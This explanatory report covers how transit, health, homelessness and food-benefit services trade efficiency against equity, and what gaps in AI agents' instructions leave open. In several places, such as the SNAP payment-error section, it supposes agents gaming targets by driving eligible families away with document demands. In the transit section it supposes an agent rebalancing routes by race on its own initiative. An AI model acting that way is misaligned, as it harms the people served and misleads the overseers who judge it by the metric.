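American agencies have also had to check who loses when they change service. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. A 2012 circular from the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) requires transit agencies to analyse the effects of fare changes and major service changes before making them. According to the Californian bus operator AC Transit, each agency sets its own threshold for "disparate impact" on minority residents and another for "disproportionate burden" on people with low incomes.

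If minority riders make up 40% of an agency's ridership but 55% of those losing a bus, the gap is 15 percentage points. An agency with a 10-point threshold would have to look for a less discriminatory alternative, but one with a 20-point threshold would not.

The test compares losses between groups but doesn't measure the quality of the remaining service. Adegoke (2026), in *How Your City Can Pass Its Federal Transit Equity Test and Still Fail Riders*, argues that an agency can therefore pass while leaving everyone with equally poor service. Adegoke and colleagues at Syracuse University applied a basic five-question screen to neighbourhoods that a standard relative measure flags as "transit deserts", where demand exceeds service. The questions included whether a bus comes every half hour at rush hour and whether service runs 12 hours a day. A neighbourhood that failed three of the five counted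 as unserved. None of the flagged neighbourhoods in Philadelphia were unserved, compared with about four in ten in Dallas and more than half in Nashville. A relative measure can thus flag neighbourhoods in a city with decent buses and understate the problem in a city with hardly any.

The legal position in late 2026 is unsettled. On 11 June the US Department of Transportation limited its Title VI regulations to intentional discrimination, through a final rule published in the Federal Register as *Rescinding Portions of Department of Transportation's Title VI Regulations* (2026). The department argued that liability for unintended effects goes beyond the statute and pushes agencies into racial balancing. It also expects lower compliance costs, although the FTA estimates that the entire Title VI submission takes each of the 100 larger agencies only 45 hours a year.

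The rule did not withdraw the circular, and the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) still listed it online in late July. Adegoke, writing in October, treats the analysis as a legal requirement. But the circular bases part of its authority on regulations that the department has now cut back, and the legal group Public Advocates considers it at serious risk. The FTA already withdrew its separate environmental justice circular in September 2025 because President Trump had rescinded the executive order behind it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *FTA Withdrew its Environmental Justice Guidance*.

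The requirement seems to remain in writing but without federal enforcement. The department expects agencies to stop submitting their disparate-impact and disproportionate-burden policies, which contain the thresholds, and without a threshold the analysis cannot produce a pass or a fail. Agencies may still run it voluntarily, as the office of U.S. Rep. Simon has urged. A board that wants the test should now include it in an agent's instructions and specify what the agent may do with the result, since an agent that rebalanced routes by race on its own initiative could expose the agency to a claim of intentional discrimination.

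### What researchers have tried with AI

Researchers have used AI to simulate passengers and to search for plans, but have chosen the priorities themselves. *Exploring Dissatisfaction in Bus Route Reduction through LLM-Calibrated Agent-Based Modeling* (Li, Yang and Zhou, 2025) simulates cuts to the bus network in Huairou, a district of Beijing, using 72,750 card swipes on 79 routes. Each simulated passenger's dissatisfaction score is a weighted sum of travel time, transfers, waiting and crowding. The weights depend on whether the passenger is elderly, disabled, a student or none of these. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the weights but did not choose which routes to cut.

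Li and colleagues removed routes one at a time until 60% were gone. Dissatisfaction barely rose over the first 15 closures, because most passengers could find another route. It rose faster after about 30 closures and steeply after about 40. If real networks behave like this, anyone who judges the harm to passengers from further cuts by the first few will badly underestimate it.

Elderly and disabled passengers reached the turning points sooner, partly because the researchers told GPT-4o in the prompt that these groups are often more sensitive to waiting and crowding, and gave it sample weights. In the final version, a minute's wait has a weight of 0.697 for an elderly passenger and 0.327 for a general one, so the same delay produces more than twice the dissatisfaction. The order of the groups stayed the same when the researchers varied the weights by 10 to 15%, but changes that small could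 hardly have reversed such a wide gap.

Transit agencies cannot observe how many people would ride a bus that does not exist, so they tend to invest where demand is already certain, which favours ridership over coverage. *Risk-Aware Planning for Transit Desert Remediation Under Demand Uncertainty* (Khoroshevskaya and Perukari, 2026) addresses this problem with an optimiser. It estimates demand from census and land-use data, gives a bonus to places where the estimate is uncertain, and updates the estimate once buses run. In simulations of 25 cities, it brought service to a median of 53.6% of transit-desert tracts in five years. Its coverage was on average 5 percentage points higher than a fixed plan's, but it did better in only 16 of the cities.

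This planner accounts for equity only through one line of its objective, which weights each tract by the inverse of its median income. A tract with a median income of $30,000 therefore counts three times as much as one with $90,000, and it would count nine times as much if the weight were squared. Khoroshevskaya and Perukari chose the weight themselves, and a transit board that used their planner would be adopting their choice.

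Ng, Raymer and colleagues (2025), in *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services*, used a computer model to redesign Chicago's transit network with shared driverless vehicles under two objectives. One minimised total costs to travellers and operators, and the other gave priority to low-income areas. The vehicles generally narrowed gaps in access to jobs, and the results were more equitable when the objective explicitly included equity.

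None of these studies had a language model agent decide where buses should go, and there may be no published test of this yet. So nobody can say with confidence whether an agent told to "improve the network" would lean towards ridership, which an agency's boarding data measure, or towards coverage of places that have no bus and therefore no boardings to record.

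## How do health systems and social services decide who comes first?

Most health systems and social services already have a rule about who comes first, whereas a transit board may never have voted on how to weigh ridership against coverage. These rules reflect a balance between efficiency and equity that people have already chosen, often after a political fight. The balance differs from one service to the next, so an agent has to find out what it is in the service where it works.

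The rule for who comes first can differ even within one hospital. In the United States, a donated liver goes first to the patients most likely to die without it, while the order for kidneys depends largely on how long patients have waited. In 1992 the political theorist Jon Elster used the term "local justice" to describe how institutions that hand out scarce goods each develop their own principles for doing so. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Street-Level AI* (2025) and argue that these principles emerge from social and political processes in each setting. If so, an AI agent cannot deduce the rule from a general theory of fairness, and a method that is official policy in one country may be illegal in another.

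### England's price for a year of healthy life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in perfect health is one QALY, and a year at a quality of life of 0.5 is half of one. The quality figures come from surveys that ask thousands of members of the public to judge how good or bad different states of health would be (NICE, 2025).

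Suppose patients with a certain cancer live for two years at a quality of life of 0.5 on current treatment, which gives them 1 QALY. A new drug would give them four years at 0.6, or 2.4 QALYs, a gain of 1.4. If the drug costs £42,000 more than current treatment, the NHS would pay £30,000 for each QALY gained.

NICE judges a treatment's cost per QALY against a range, which rose in spring 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000. Its manual sets no exact cut-off. Below £25,000, a committee normally bases its decision on cost-effectiveness. Above that, it must also discuss how certain the estimate is, what benefits the QALY misses and how the treatment affects health inequalities. As the figure rises above £35,000, the committee needs an increasingly strong case for recommending the treatment.

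The limit exists because the NHS has a fixed budget, so money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care. If the NHS could buy a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, the £42,000 would produce 1.68 QALYs, and the new drug would leave the population 0.28 QALYs worse off for each patient treated. At £35,000 per QALY, the same sum would produce only 1.2 QALYs elsewhere, fewer than the drug would. NICE wants committees to see both calculations when they apply a special weighting.

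The main weighting is for severity. NICE normally counts every QALY equally, but it can count those of severely ill patients for more:

| Weight | Share of future health lost | Or QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 85% | Fewer than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 |

If the two measures disagree, the higher weight applies. With a weight of 1.2, the cancer drug's 1.4 QALYs count as 1.68, and its price falls to £25,000 per QALY. With a weight of 1.7, they count as 2.38, at about £17,600 each. A weight of 1.7 means the NHS may give up as many as 1.7 QALYs of other people's health to provide one to the most severely ill. The weight is an exchange rate like the one α sets in a welfare function, but a public body has published it. Under the manual, a treatment may merit a recommendation even if it lowers the population's total health.

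An agent that applies the weights without discounting future health can overstate patients' claim on the budget. NICE counts each future year of health for 3.5% less than the year before. *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024, updated in September 2026) leaves out discounting to keep its example simple. The example is of 20-year-olds whose illness halves their quality of life and kills them at 70 instead of 80. They can expect 25 QALYs (50 years at 0.5), where healthy people would have 60. Without discounting, they lose 35 QALYs and would get the top weight. With discounting, the healthy total is about 25 QALYs and the patients' total about 12, so the loss is 13 QALYs, or 53%, and the weight is 1.2.

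The two measures also favour different people. An 80-year-old with 6 expected QALYs left cannot lose 12, but gets the top weight if an illness takes 95% of those 6. Both measures count only future health. A patient who has been ill since childhood gets the same weight as one with the same prospects who fell ill last month, so "priority to the worst off" here means priority to those with the worst prospects, rather than those who have had the worst lives.

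NICE gives health inequality no numerical weight, but a committee may go above its usual range if robust evidence shows that a treatment substantially affects it, as NICE says it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. Very rare diseases have a separate programme, where the limit starts at £100,000 per QALY and reaches £300,000 for treatments that add at least 30 QALYs per patient. Some patients with very rare diseases can therefore get a treatment that NICE would refuse to people who are just as ill with a more common disease.

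### Who set the price

The health minister Merron (2026), in *Prescription Drugs*, told the House of Lords that the increase in the threshold was part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. Economists did not calculate the new range. The UK government also gave ministers the power to set the threshold themselves, in regulations that took effect on 24 March 2026. In its impact assessment, the government argued that elected politicians should balance affordability, access to medicines and "a flourishing economy". The third aim belongs to industrial policy and is neither efficiency nor equity in the distribution of health.

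Most respondents to the consultation disliked the plan, and 76% of the 203 opposed letting NICE change its procedures without consultation after a ministerial order, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026). Many feared political interference, and some warned that a higher threshold could reduce the population's health by pushing out better-value care. The government went ahead, calling the threshold "a matter of public policy".

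The gains from the change are easier to see than the losses. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. In November, the drug industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Neither figure includes the patients who lose other care, and nobody has a list of them. Participants in NICE's public dialogue on severity were surprised to learn that it does not know where care is displaced. Many became more cautious about giving severe conditions extra weight once they understood that other care would be displaced. An agent working from NHS data would also be unable to identify these losses, since the records would show who received a new drug but not whose care it displaced.

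An agent also has to know the date of the policy it is applying. NICE does not routinely reopen rejections made under the old range, so its earlier guidance does not reliably show what it would accept today. The severity weights may also change. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) describes a larger survey of public preferences, commissioned with the health department, that could inform the weights.

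### What American law forbids

An agent that ranked treatments by cost per QALY would be following policy in England, but the US government could not use that ranking as a cut-off for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the health secretary from using a QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for what Medicare covers or pays (Social Security Administration, *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*). It also forbids using comparative research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less than extending someone else's.

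The ban responds to the objection that QALYs count the same added years of life as worth less for disabled people. Suppose a $600,000 treatment gives ten more years of life. For someone who would otherwise be in perfect health, that is 10 QALYs at $60,000 each. For someone with a disability rated 0.6 in the survey, it is 6 QALYs at $100,000 each. With a limit of $80,000 per QALY, only the first patient gets the treatment, although both would gain ten years. The National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, argued in 2019 that the measure perpetuates a long history of devaluing disabled people's lives. England's severity weight can reduce this effect for some patients but does not remove it, because the weight applies only when a disability causes a large loss of future health.

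Defenders of the QALY can reply that somebody has to compare treatments when the budget is fixed, and that a published measure at least lets people see how the comparison is made. This argument is stronger in England than in the United States because Medicare, unlike the NHS, does not have to fit its spending into a fixed annual budget.

The ban is still contested in the United States. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208, along party lines, to extend it to all federal health programmes, including Medicaid and veterans' care, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’*. Supporters reintroduced the proposal in June 2025 as the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*.

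### Kidneys and ventilators

The United States does rank patients openly when the resource is an organ. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network keeps the national registry and writes the rules. Kidney policies generally aim to get the most benefit from transplants while reducing racial and socioeconomic disparities, according to Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*

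The network's points system, introduced in 2014 and amended since, expresses these aims as points. A patient earns one point for each year of waiting. Waiting time counts from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later, which helps people who had trouble reaching a specialist. Someone who once donated an organ gets four points, equal to four years of waiting. Patients whose antibodies rule out nearly all donors get far more, because a suitable kidney may come up only once. Children also get priority, and distance from the donor hospital counts.

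Those rules mostly serve equity by keeping the queue fair and helping people who have few chances. A separate rule serves efficiency by giving the fifth of adult candidates likely to live longest after a transplant priority for the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest. The estimate of how long a candidate will live is based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. Without this rule, a kidney that could work for decades might go to somebody who would need it for only a few years.

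Asking people what is fair would not reproduce this list. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred different organ policies. The 20 members of the public they interviewed themselves disagreed about which facts about a patient mattered, and four changed their minds during the conversation. The sample is small, but it suggests that there is no settled public opinion to base the points on, so they depend on the network's authority to decide.

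Ventilator rules had to work faster and with less information. Under New York's 2015 guidelines, written for an influenza pandemic, doctors would first exclude patients who would probably die almost immediately even on a ventilator. They would then score the others with SOFA, a scale from 0 to 24 that adds up scores for failure in six organ systems. Patients with low scores who needed a ventilator came first because they were most likely to survive. Within each priority band, the hospital would choose at random. Doctors would reassess everyone after 48 and 120 hours, and could take a ventilator away from a patient who was not improving. The guidelines aimed to save the most lives while giving patients with similar apparent prospects an equal chance.

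A University of Pittsburgh framework, which many American hospitals drew on in 2020, originally also added penalty points for other illnesses that shorten life, with the heaviest penalty for patients likely to die within a year. Under that version, a patient with a SOFA score of 9 who was healthy before the infection would have come ahead of one with a score of 5 and a cancer that would probably be fatal within months. New York would have put the cancer patient first. Both rules were presented as ways to get the most good from each machine, but New York's counted lives saved, while Pittsburgh's also gave some weight to how long survivors were likely to live.

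Civil rights law limited these rules as well. Alabama's older plan had suggested that severe intellectual disability could make someone a poor candidate for a ventilator. The state removed the plan in April 2020 after a federal civil rights inquiry.

### Vulnerability first or outcome first

American homelessness services mostly prioritise the people at greatest risk, even if others would benefit more from the help. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues call this "vulnerability first" and contrast it with medical triage, which often favours the patients who will improve most. The alternative in homelessness services is "outcome first", which directs help to the households expected to benefit most.

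Federal policy pulls in both directions. It tells services to reach the most vulnerable but measures their effectiveness by how many of the people they serve become homeless again, as Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, point out. Suppose there is one place in transitional housing, which offers longer-term accommodation with support, and three households that will otherwise go to an emergency shelter:

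| Household | Chance of returning to homelessness after shelter | Chance after transitional housing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| B | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

A rule that puts vulnerability first gives the place to A, although B would gain the most from having it. A transitional housing programme that aims to minimise returns to homelessness among its own residents should choose C, who would probably have managed without the place. "Outcome first" can therefore mean choosing either B or C, and an agent told to "improve outcomes" would need to know which is intended.

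Members of the public also split on this question. In an experiment by Kube and colleagues, described by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 458 people chose between pairs of households based on real records from St. Louis. Some consistently favoured the household at higher risk of returning to homelessness, while others consistently favoured the one at lower risk. Showing risk predictions to undecided participants pushed them towards the lower-risk household. A caseworker who sees an agent's forecast might shift in the same way, even if nobody has changed the policy.

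Mashiat and colleagues prove that two reasonable tests of fairness between groups of households generally conflict. One compares how much each group gains over its worst option, and the other compares how far each group falls short of its best. If the right service could cut families' risk of returning to homelessness by 40 points and single adults' risk by 20, and each group gets a 10-point cut, the gains are equal, but families fall 30 points short of their best and single adults only 10. An allocation can pass both tests only if the groups have the same amount to gain on average. In records from a regional homelessness system, the two tests gave different answers on whether the actual allocation favoured households with children or those without.

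### The questionnaire behind the queue

Most American communities use a process called coordinated entry to give the most vulnerable people priority for homeless services. Households in an area go through the same assessment and join a single list, rather than asking each agency for help separately. When a place opens, it is supposed to go to the highest-priority household that qualifies.

Many areas based that priority on the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a short questionnaire about housing history, health and social support that someone with little training can administer. The version for single adults in the St. Louis records has 35 questions, such as where the person sleeps most often and how long it has been since they had stable housing. A fixed rubric turns the answers into a score. More than a thousand North American communities have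 used the questionnaire.

Critics say the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire used to rank homeless households for housing, is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complicated needs. It relies on what people choose to tell a stranger, so somebody who hides a drug problem or an assault will look less vulnerable than they are. If some groups have more reason to distrust the assessor, their scores will tend to be too low. The firm that helped create the questionnaire announced in 2020 that it would phase out the tool, but St. Louis was still collecting scores between 2021 and 2024. An agent that ranked households by the score would follow the local rule but reproduce the score's errors.

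### What caseworkers do with the rules

Even an accurate score would not show who gets housing, because staff do not simply work down the list. In a 1980 book, the political scientist Michael Lipsky called these staff "street-level bureaucrats", meaning public employees, such as caseworkers and police officers, who deal with people directly and have discretion over how to apply policy. They have too little time for their cases, and their agencies' goals are often vague or contradictory. So they develop shortcuts for ordinary cases and save their attention for the rest, and what they do becomes the policy that people experience.

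In *Discretionary Trees* (2023), Pokharel, Das and Fowler looked for this pattern in St. Louis records from 2007 to 2014, before the service had a formula for priority. They trained a program to predict which service each household received, using short decision trees with at most four questions each. These simple rules matched 9,481 of 12,546 decisions. They treated the other 3,065, nearly a quarter, as discretionary.

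They then studied two groups of exceptions. In 688 cases the rules predicted emergency shelter but the caseworker gave transitional housing, and in 749 the reverse happened. Households in both groups were less vulnerable than those for whom the rules had predicted the same service. The 688 who moved up also had more to gain from transitional housing than a random selection would have, while the 749 who moved down did not lose significantly more than a random selection would have. Caseworkers had no forecasts to help them, but they seem to have followed the usual rule for the most vulnerable households and sometimes favoured those who would benefit most among the others.

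This is good evidence that practice mixed the two principles, but it does not establish that the caseworkers chose well. The gains are estimates from a statistical model. If caseworkers picked people who would have done well anyway, for reasons not in the records, the estimates would overstate the effect of the housing. Some of what looks like discretion may also have been due to a full shelter or a missing form. The 688 households were only about one in eighteen of the total.

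A more complex program predicted the caseworkers' decisions much better than the short trees did, so the researchers conclude that staff were consistent. But consistent decisions can still be unfair, since an office with a settled prejudice would also be predictable. Under one of the trees, low-income households headed by men got transitional housing if they had called the hotline before or were under 23, while women had to be under 19. There may have been a good reason for the difference, such as higher rates of disability or addiction among the men.

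Federal policy later required services to prioritise people by vulnerability. This probably made placements like the 688 harder to justify, but it did not end caseworkers' discretion. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues found that in the more recent St. Louis data, the official scores still do not predict caseworkers' decisions very well. An agent given only the written rule would therefore allocate housing differently from the staff it assists. An agent trained on past decisions would follow their practice more closely, but it would copy both their judgement and their mistakes without anyone having approved either.

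### Benefits, where staff time is scarce

Cash and food benefits work differently because eligibility is usually a legal right. Federal law requires states to provide SNAP food assistance to every eligible household that applies, and one family's benefit does not use up another's. A caseworker has no business deciding that an eligible applicant deserves it less than the next one. (Some help does run out. Rental vouchers in the United States have a capped budget and long waiting lists.)

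Staff time is scarce, and the law sets part of the order in which applicants get it. States normally have 30 days to decide a SNAP application, but only seven for households with almost no income or savings, so the shorter deadline gives priority to the worst off. Within those deadlines, the office chooses the order. A target can distort that order even when it matches the legal deadline. If a manager tells an agent to maximise the share of applications decided within 30 days, the target gives it no reason to process one that is already 31 days old, because finishing it would not raise that share.

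The office also has to weigh paying people who do not qualify against refusing people who do. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the same benefit, 900 of them are eligible, and the office would currently approve all 1,000. Asking everyone for one more document would stop 60 of the 100 wrongful payments, but 45 eligible people would fail to produce it and get nothing. The office should ask for the document only if it considers a wrongful refusal less than one and a third times as bad as a wrongful payment.

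The usual statistics make that choice look easier than it is. Requiring the extra document cuts the share of payments that are wrong from 10% to about 4.5%, but that figure leaves out the 45 people refused. SNAP's payment error rate, on which the new federal penalties depend, also covers only households that receive benefits, while wrongful denials are counted in a separate measure. An agent told to reduce the payment error rate could therefore succeed by making more eligible people give up.

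Courts have sometimes put protecting recipients ahead of saving money. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, even though some ineligible people would keep receiving money in the meantime. The Court reasoned that recipients whose payments were wrongly stopped may have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal.

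## How do gaps arise in an agent's instructions?

A public body can have a settled rule about who comes first and still leave it out of what it tells an agent. Whoever writes the instruction may not know the rule, or may think it too obvious to mention. The gaps take several forms:

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Only one value is named | "Schedule the vans efficiently" |
| Two values are named, with no weights | "Balance ridership and coverage" |
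| A proxy stands in for the goal | "Call the patients with the highest predicted costs", when the aim is to help the sickest |
| The population or the period is undefined | "Give each district its fair share", without saying whether that means this week or this year |
| A rule written for one level of scarcity is used at another | "Families first", written when most single adults got a home too |
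| Ties and exceptions are left open | "Longest wait first", when 40 people joined the list on the same day |

An instruction can name two values but leave open how much weight each should get. For example, "balance ridership and coverage" would fit a 60/40 split, a 40/60 split or the same service on every route. Researchers have given language models instructions like this in a simulation where the model plays a mayor.

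A gap is easier to miss when the instructions leave the population undefined. Suppose the dial-a-ride manager tells the agent to share trips between the town and the villages in proportion to demand. Town residents made 48 of the 58 requests, so the villages get 17% of the trips. If a third of the area's residents live in the villages, sharing by population would give them 33%. Villagers may have stopped phoning because the service always turned them down. If so, an agent that counts requests will mistake the effect of its own past refusals for low demand.

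An agent's instructions may not include a rule for breaking ties. Suppose 40 applicants with the same priority need housing and only 12 homes are available. New York's ventilator guidelines told hospitals to choose at random within a priority band. Without a rule like that, an agent may take the first 12 rows of the file, and if the file is alphabetical, applicants whose surnames come late in the alphabet will wait longer.

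### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have studied this problem in contracts for decades. They call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what the parties must do in some possible situation. Nearly every contract is incomplete. People cannot foresee everything, writing down what they can foresee takes time, and some terms would be useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept them.

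In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argued that the objective people give an AI system is incomplete in the same way. They added that incomplete contracts between people mostly work, because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose the van manager tells a new human driver to "do as many trips as you can". The driver will not leave a confused passenger at the wrong address to save four minutes, even if the manager has not forbidden it. If the driver did, a tribunal would treat the duty of care as part of the job. An AI system given the same objective has no such terms unless somebody builds them in or the system learns them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on how AI systems could learn them.

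Language models have since learned much of this from human writing, and a current one would hardly need an explicit instruction about the confused passenger. Allocation is harder because custom often provides no answer. Everybody agrees that passengers shouldn't be abandoned, but people disagree about whether one villager's trip to dialysis should come before three shopping trips in town, so a model that had learned every custom would still have to choose. Where a local custom does exist, as among the St. Louis caseworkers who sometimes favoured the households with most to gain, it may not appear in any document the agent can read.

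*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) restates the contract view in terms of principals and agents. A human employee may neglect the employer's goals in favour of their own. LaCroix argues that an AI system has no values of its own, but that its objective can still diverge from the principal's because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. That account describes an optimiser better than a language model, which may come out of training with leanings that nobody wrote down. LaCroix adds that trouble can also arise when the principal cannot check what the system did, or when several principals want different things. The van service has a manager, an authority that pays for it and passengers in two places, and an objective that suits one of them perfectly could still fail the others.

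Instructions also can't list every case, because there are too many. If ten yes-or-no facts about a passenger matter, such as whether the trip is medical and whether the person has a car, there are 1,024 kinds of passenger and 523,776 pairs to rank. A points formula, such as the one the American kidney network uses, avoids the list. But the formula also decides cases its designers never considered, and some of the results will be unintended. It also can't account for an eleventh fact that they didn't think of.

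### An algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented example of a proxy going wrong comes from American health care in the 2010s. Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra attention to patients with complicated illnesses. They chose patients using commercial algorithms that gave each person a risk score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). It automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and those between the 55th and 96th percentiles might get in if their doctor supported it.

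The programme was for people with high future health needs, but no hospital database records those. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that the developers instead chose future health costs, which the data did contain. Sick people do cost more, and the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But a patient who needs $8,000 of treatment and can get only half of it costs $4,000, so the algorithm would rank that patient the same as someone who needs $4,000 of treatment and gets all of it.

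Black patients were more often in the first position. The researchers studied nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital, where care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year, according to Healthcare Dive. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, according to NIHCM, a health-care research foundation. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%.

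That second figure also depends on a proxy, because it comes from evening out the number of chronic illnesses. Counting illnesses is much closer to need than counting dollars, but it gives mild asthma and kidney failure equal weight. It also doesn't measure who would gain most from the programme, which matters if the rule is "outcome first" rather than "vulnerability first". The developers' choice to predict costs was wrong for a programme meant to find the sickest patients, but a hospital that ran the programme mainly to save money could have defended it. An instruction to "find high-risk patients" could have meant either the sickest patients or the most expensive ones.

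Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer changed the algorithm's target from cost alone to a combination of predicted cost and predicted illness, which cut one measure of the bias by more than four-fifths. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that in October 2019 New York's regulators told Optum, the manufacturer, to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

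Obermeyer told senators in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms in this family were still in use. According to KFF Health News, Obermeyer also testified that it was unclear whether this particular one was still on the market. That year the federal government adopted a rule that applies discrimination law to tools supporting decisions about patient care, from software to paper flowcharts. A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the health department, HHS, says it still enforces the protections against racial discrimination.

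### Boston's school timetable

Boston's public schools shared buses, so their start times were staggered at about 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Many high schools had the earliest slot, despite medical evidence that early starts deprive teenagers of sleep and harm their health. In December 2017 the school committee voted unanimously for high schools to start later and younger children to finish earlier. The district then published a new timetable, based on an optimiser built at MIT by Dimitris Bertsimas and two colleagues.

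The timetable met the policy's stated goals. The share of high school students starting after 8:00 would have risen from about a quarter to more than 90%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 p.m. would have fallen from a third to about 15%. But unless the city paid for more buses, other schools had to take the early slot that the high schools gave up. Many elementary schools got it, and some would have opened at around 7:15, about two hours earlier than before.

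Their pupils would have finished school by early afternoon and needed someone to look after them. Parents protested at once. Civil rights groups also objected, because parents with fixed shifts and little money for childcare would have found it hardest to adjust. About two weeks after the vote, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the timetable for the coming school year.

So the old timetable stayed. Keeping it was also an allocation, and it disadvantaged the high school students who kept starting early. Defenders of the new plan said that the old one disproportionately gave the most convenient times to schools with whiter and better-off pupils, and that the optimiser would have spread those times more evenly. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts argued that people should not blame the algorithm for doing what officials had asked.

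That seems right, and it means the fault was in the request. The main priorities concerned teenagers' sleep, young children's afternoons and the cost of buses, but many families cared most about how much their own schedule would shift. Even an objective that included disruption would have needed a way to measure it. Moving 60 schools by 20 minutes and moving ten schools by two hours both total 1,200 minutes, but parents at the ten schools would not consider them equal.

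The district did keep the MIT team's bus-routing software, which took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million a year. Better routing moved the district towards the efficiency-equity frontier without making any child get up earlier, so nobody had to agree on whose mornings mattered more.

### What the food-assistance penalty rewards

An agent's instructions can also inherit a gap from the target its agency has to meet. From October 2027, American states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP food benefits if they make too many payment errors. No Kid Hungry's *2026 SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) sets out the scale:

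| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | Nothing |
| 6% to 8% | 5% |
| 8% to 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

FOX 4's *USDA* (2026) gives the national rate for the 2025 fiscal year as 10.62%, and News From The States reported that 41 states were above 6%.

The SNAP payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments, divided by all the benefits the state authorised. It doesn't measure timeliness or wrongful refusals, according to *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), a guide from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies. A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers refusals, suspensions and terminations. A state that does badly on that measure has to write a corrective action plan. It doesn't have to pay a share of benefits, and Congress abolished the bonuses for good access in 2018, according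 to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group.

FRAC gives the extreme case of a state that refuses every applicant and so has a payment error rate of zero. A more realistic example shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a state issues $1 billion a year in benefits. Households with irregular earnings, whose benefits are hard to calculate, receive $100 million, with errors worth 30% of that amount. Everyone else receives $900 million, with errors worth 8%. Errors total $102 million, a rate of 10.2%, so the state owes 15% of all benefits, or $150 million.

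An agent told to cut the error rate could bring it down to 9.2% by preventing a third of the errors in the difficult cases. The state would then owe 10% of benefits, or $100 million. The agent could also reach 9.2% by asking the households in those cases for so many documents that half of them gave up. Errors would fall to $87 million out of $950 million, and the state would owe only $95 million. The second method is easier and saves the state $5 million more, but families lose $50 million in food benefits.

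The separate measure of refusals would not reliably catch this. FRAC points out that when an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, reviewers count the refusal as correct because the applicant didn't complete the interview. An agent that made interviews hard to book could therefore do well on both measures.

Wrongful refusals already seem to be common. In 2024, before the new law, the national case and procedural error rate was 43.81%, and Georgia's was 82.3%. FRAC treats such figures as the share of eligible people whom states wrongly turned away, which overstates the problem, because the rate covers only the refusals and closures that reviewers checked and includes procedural mistakes. Even so, more than two-fifths of the checked cases failed, so it is a mistake to leave this measure out of an incentive.

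There is also a serious case for the penalties. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, argues that critics overlook the low-income households that improper payments affect most. Underpaid families go short of food, and states can recover overpayments from families who have probably spent the money. An agent judged by the error rate would be rewarded for calculating benefits correctly, which would help these families, but it would be rewarded just as much for driving them away.

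The rate is an imperfect measure even of accuracy. It ignores discrepancies up to a threshold, currently $58 a month. Since 2022, some procedural errors have made the whole benefit count as an overpayment, even if the household was eligible and got the right amount, according to CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*. An agent with limited time would therefore lower the rate more by chasing a missing form than by fixing a $50 underpayment. Each state reviews only about 1,000 cases a year, and *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that chance alone will make states' costs swing considerably from year to year. A manager could easily credit an agent for a fall in the rate that was due to sampling.

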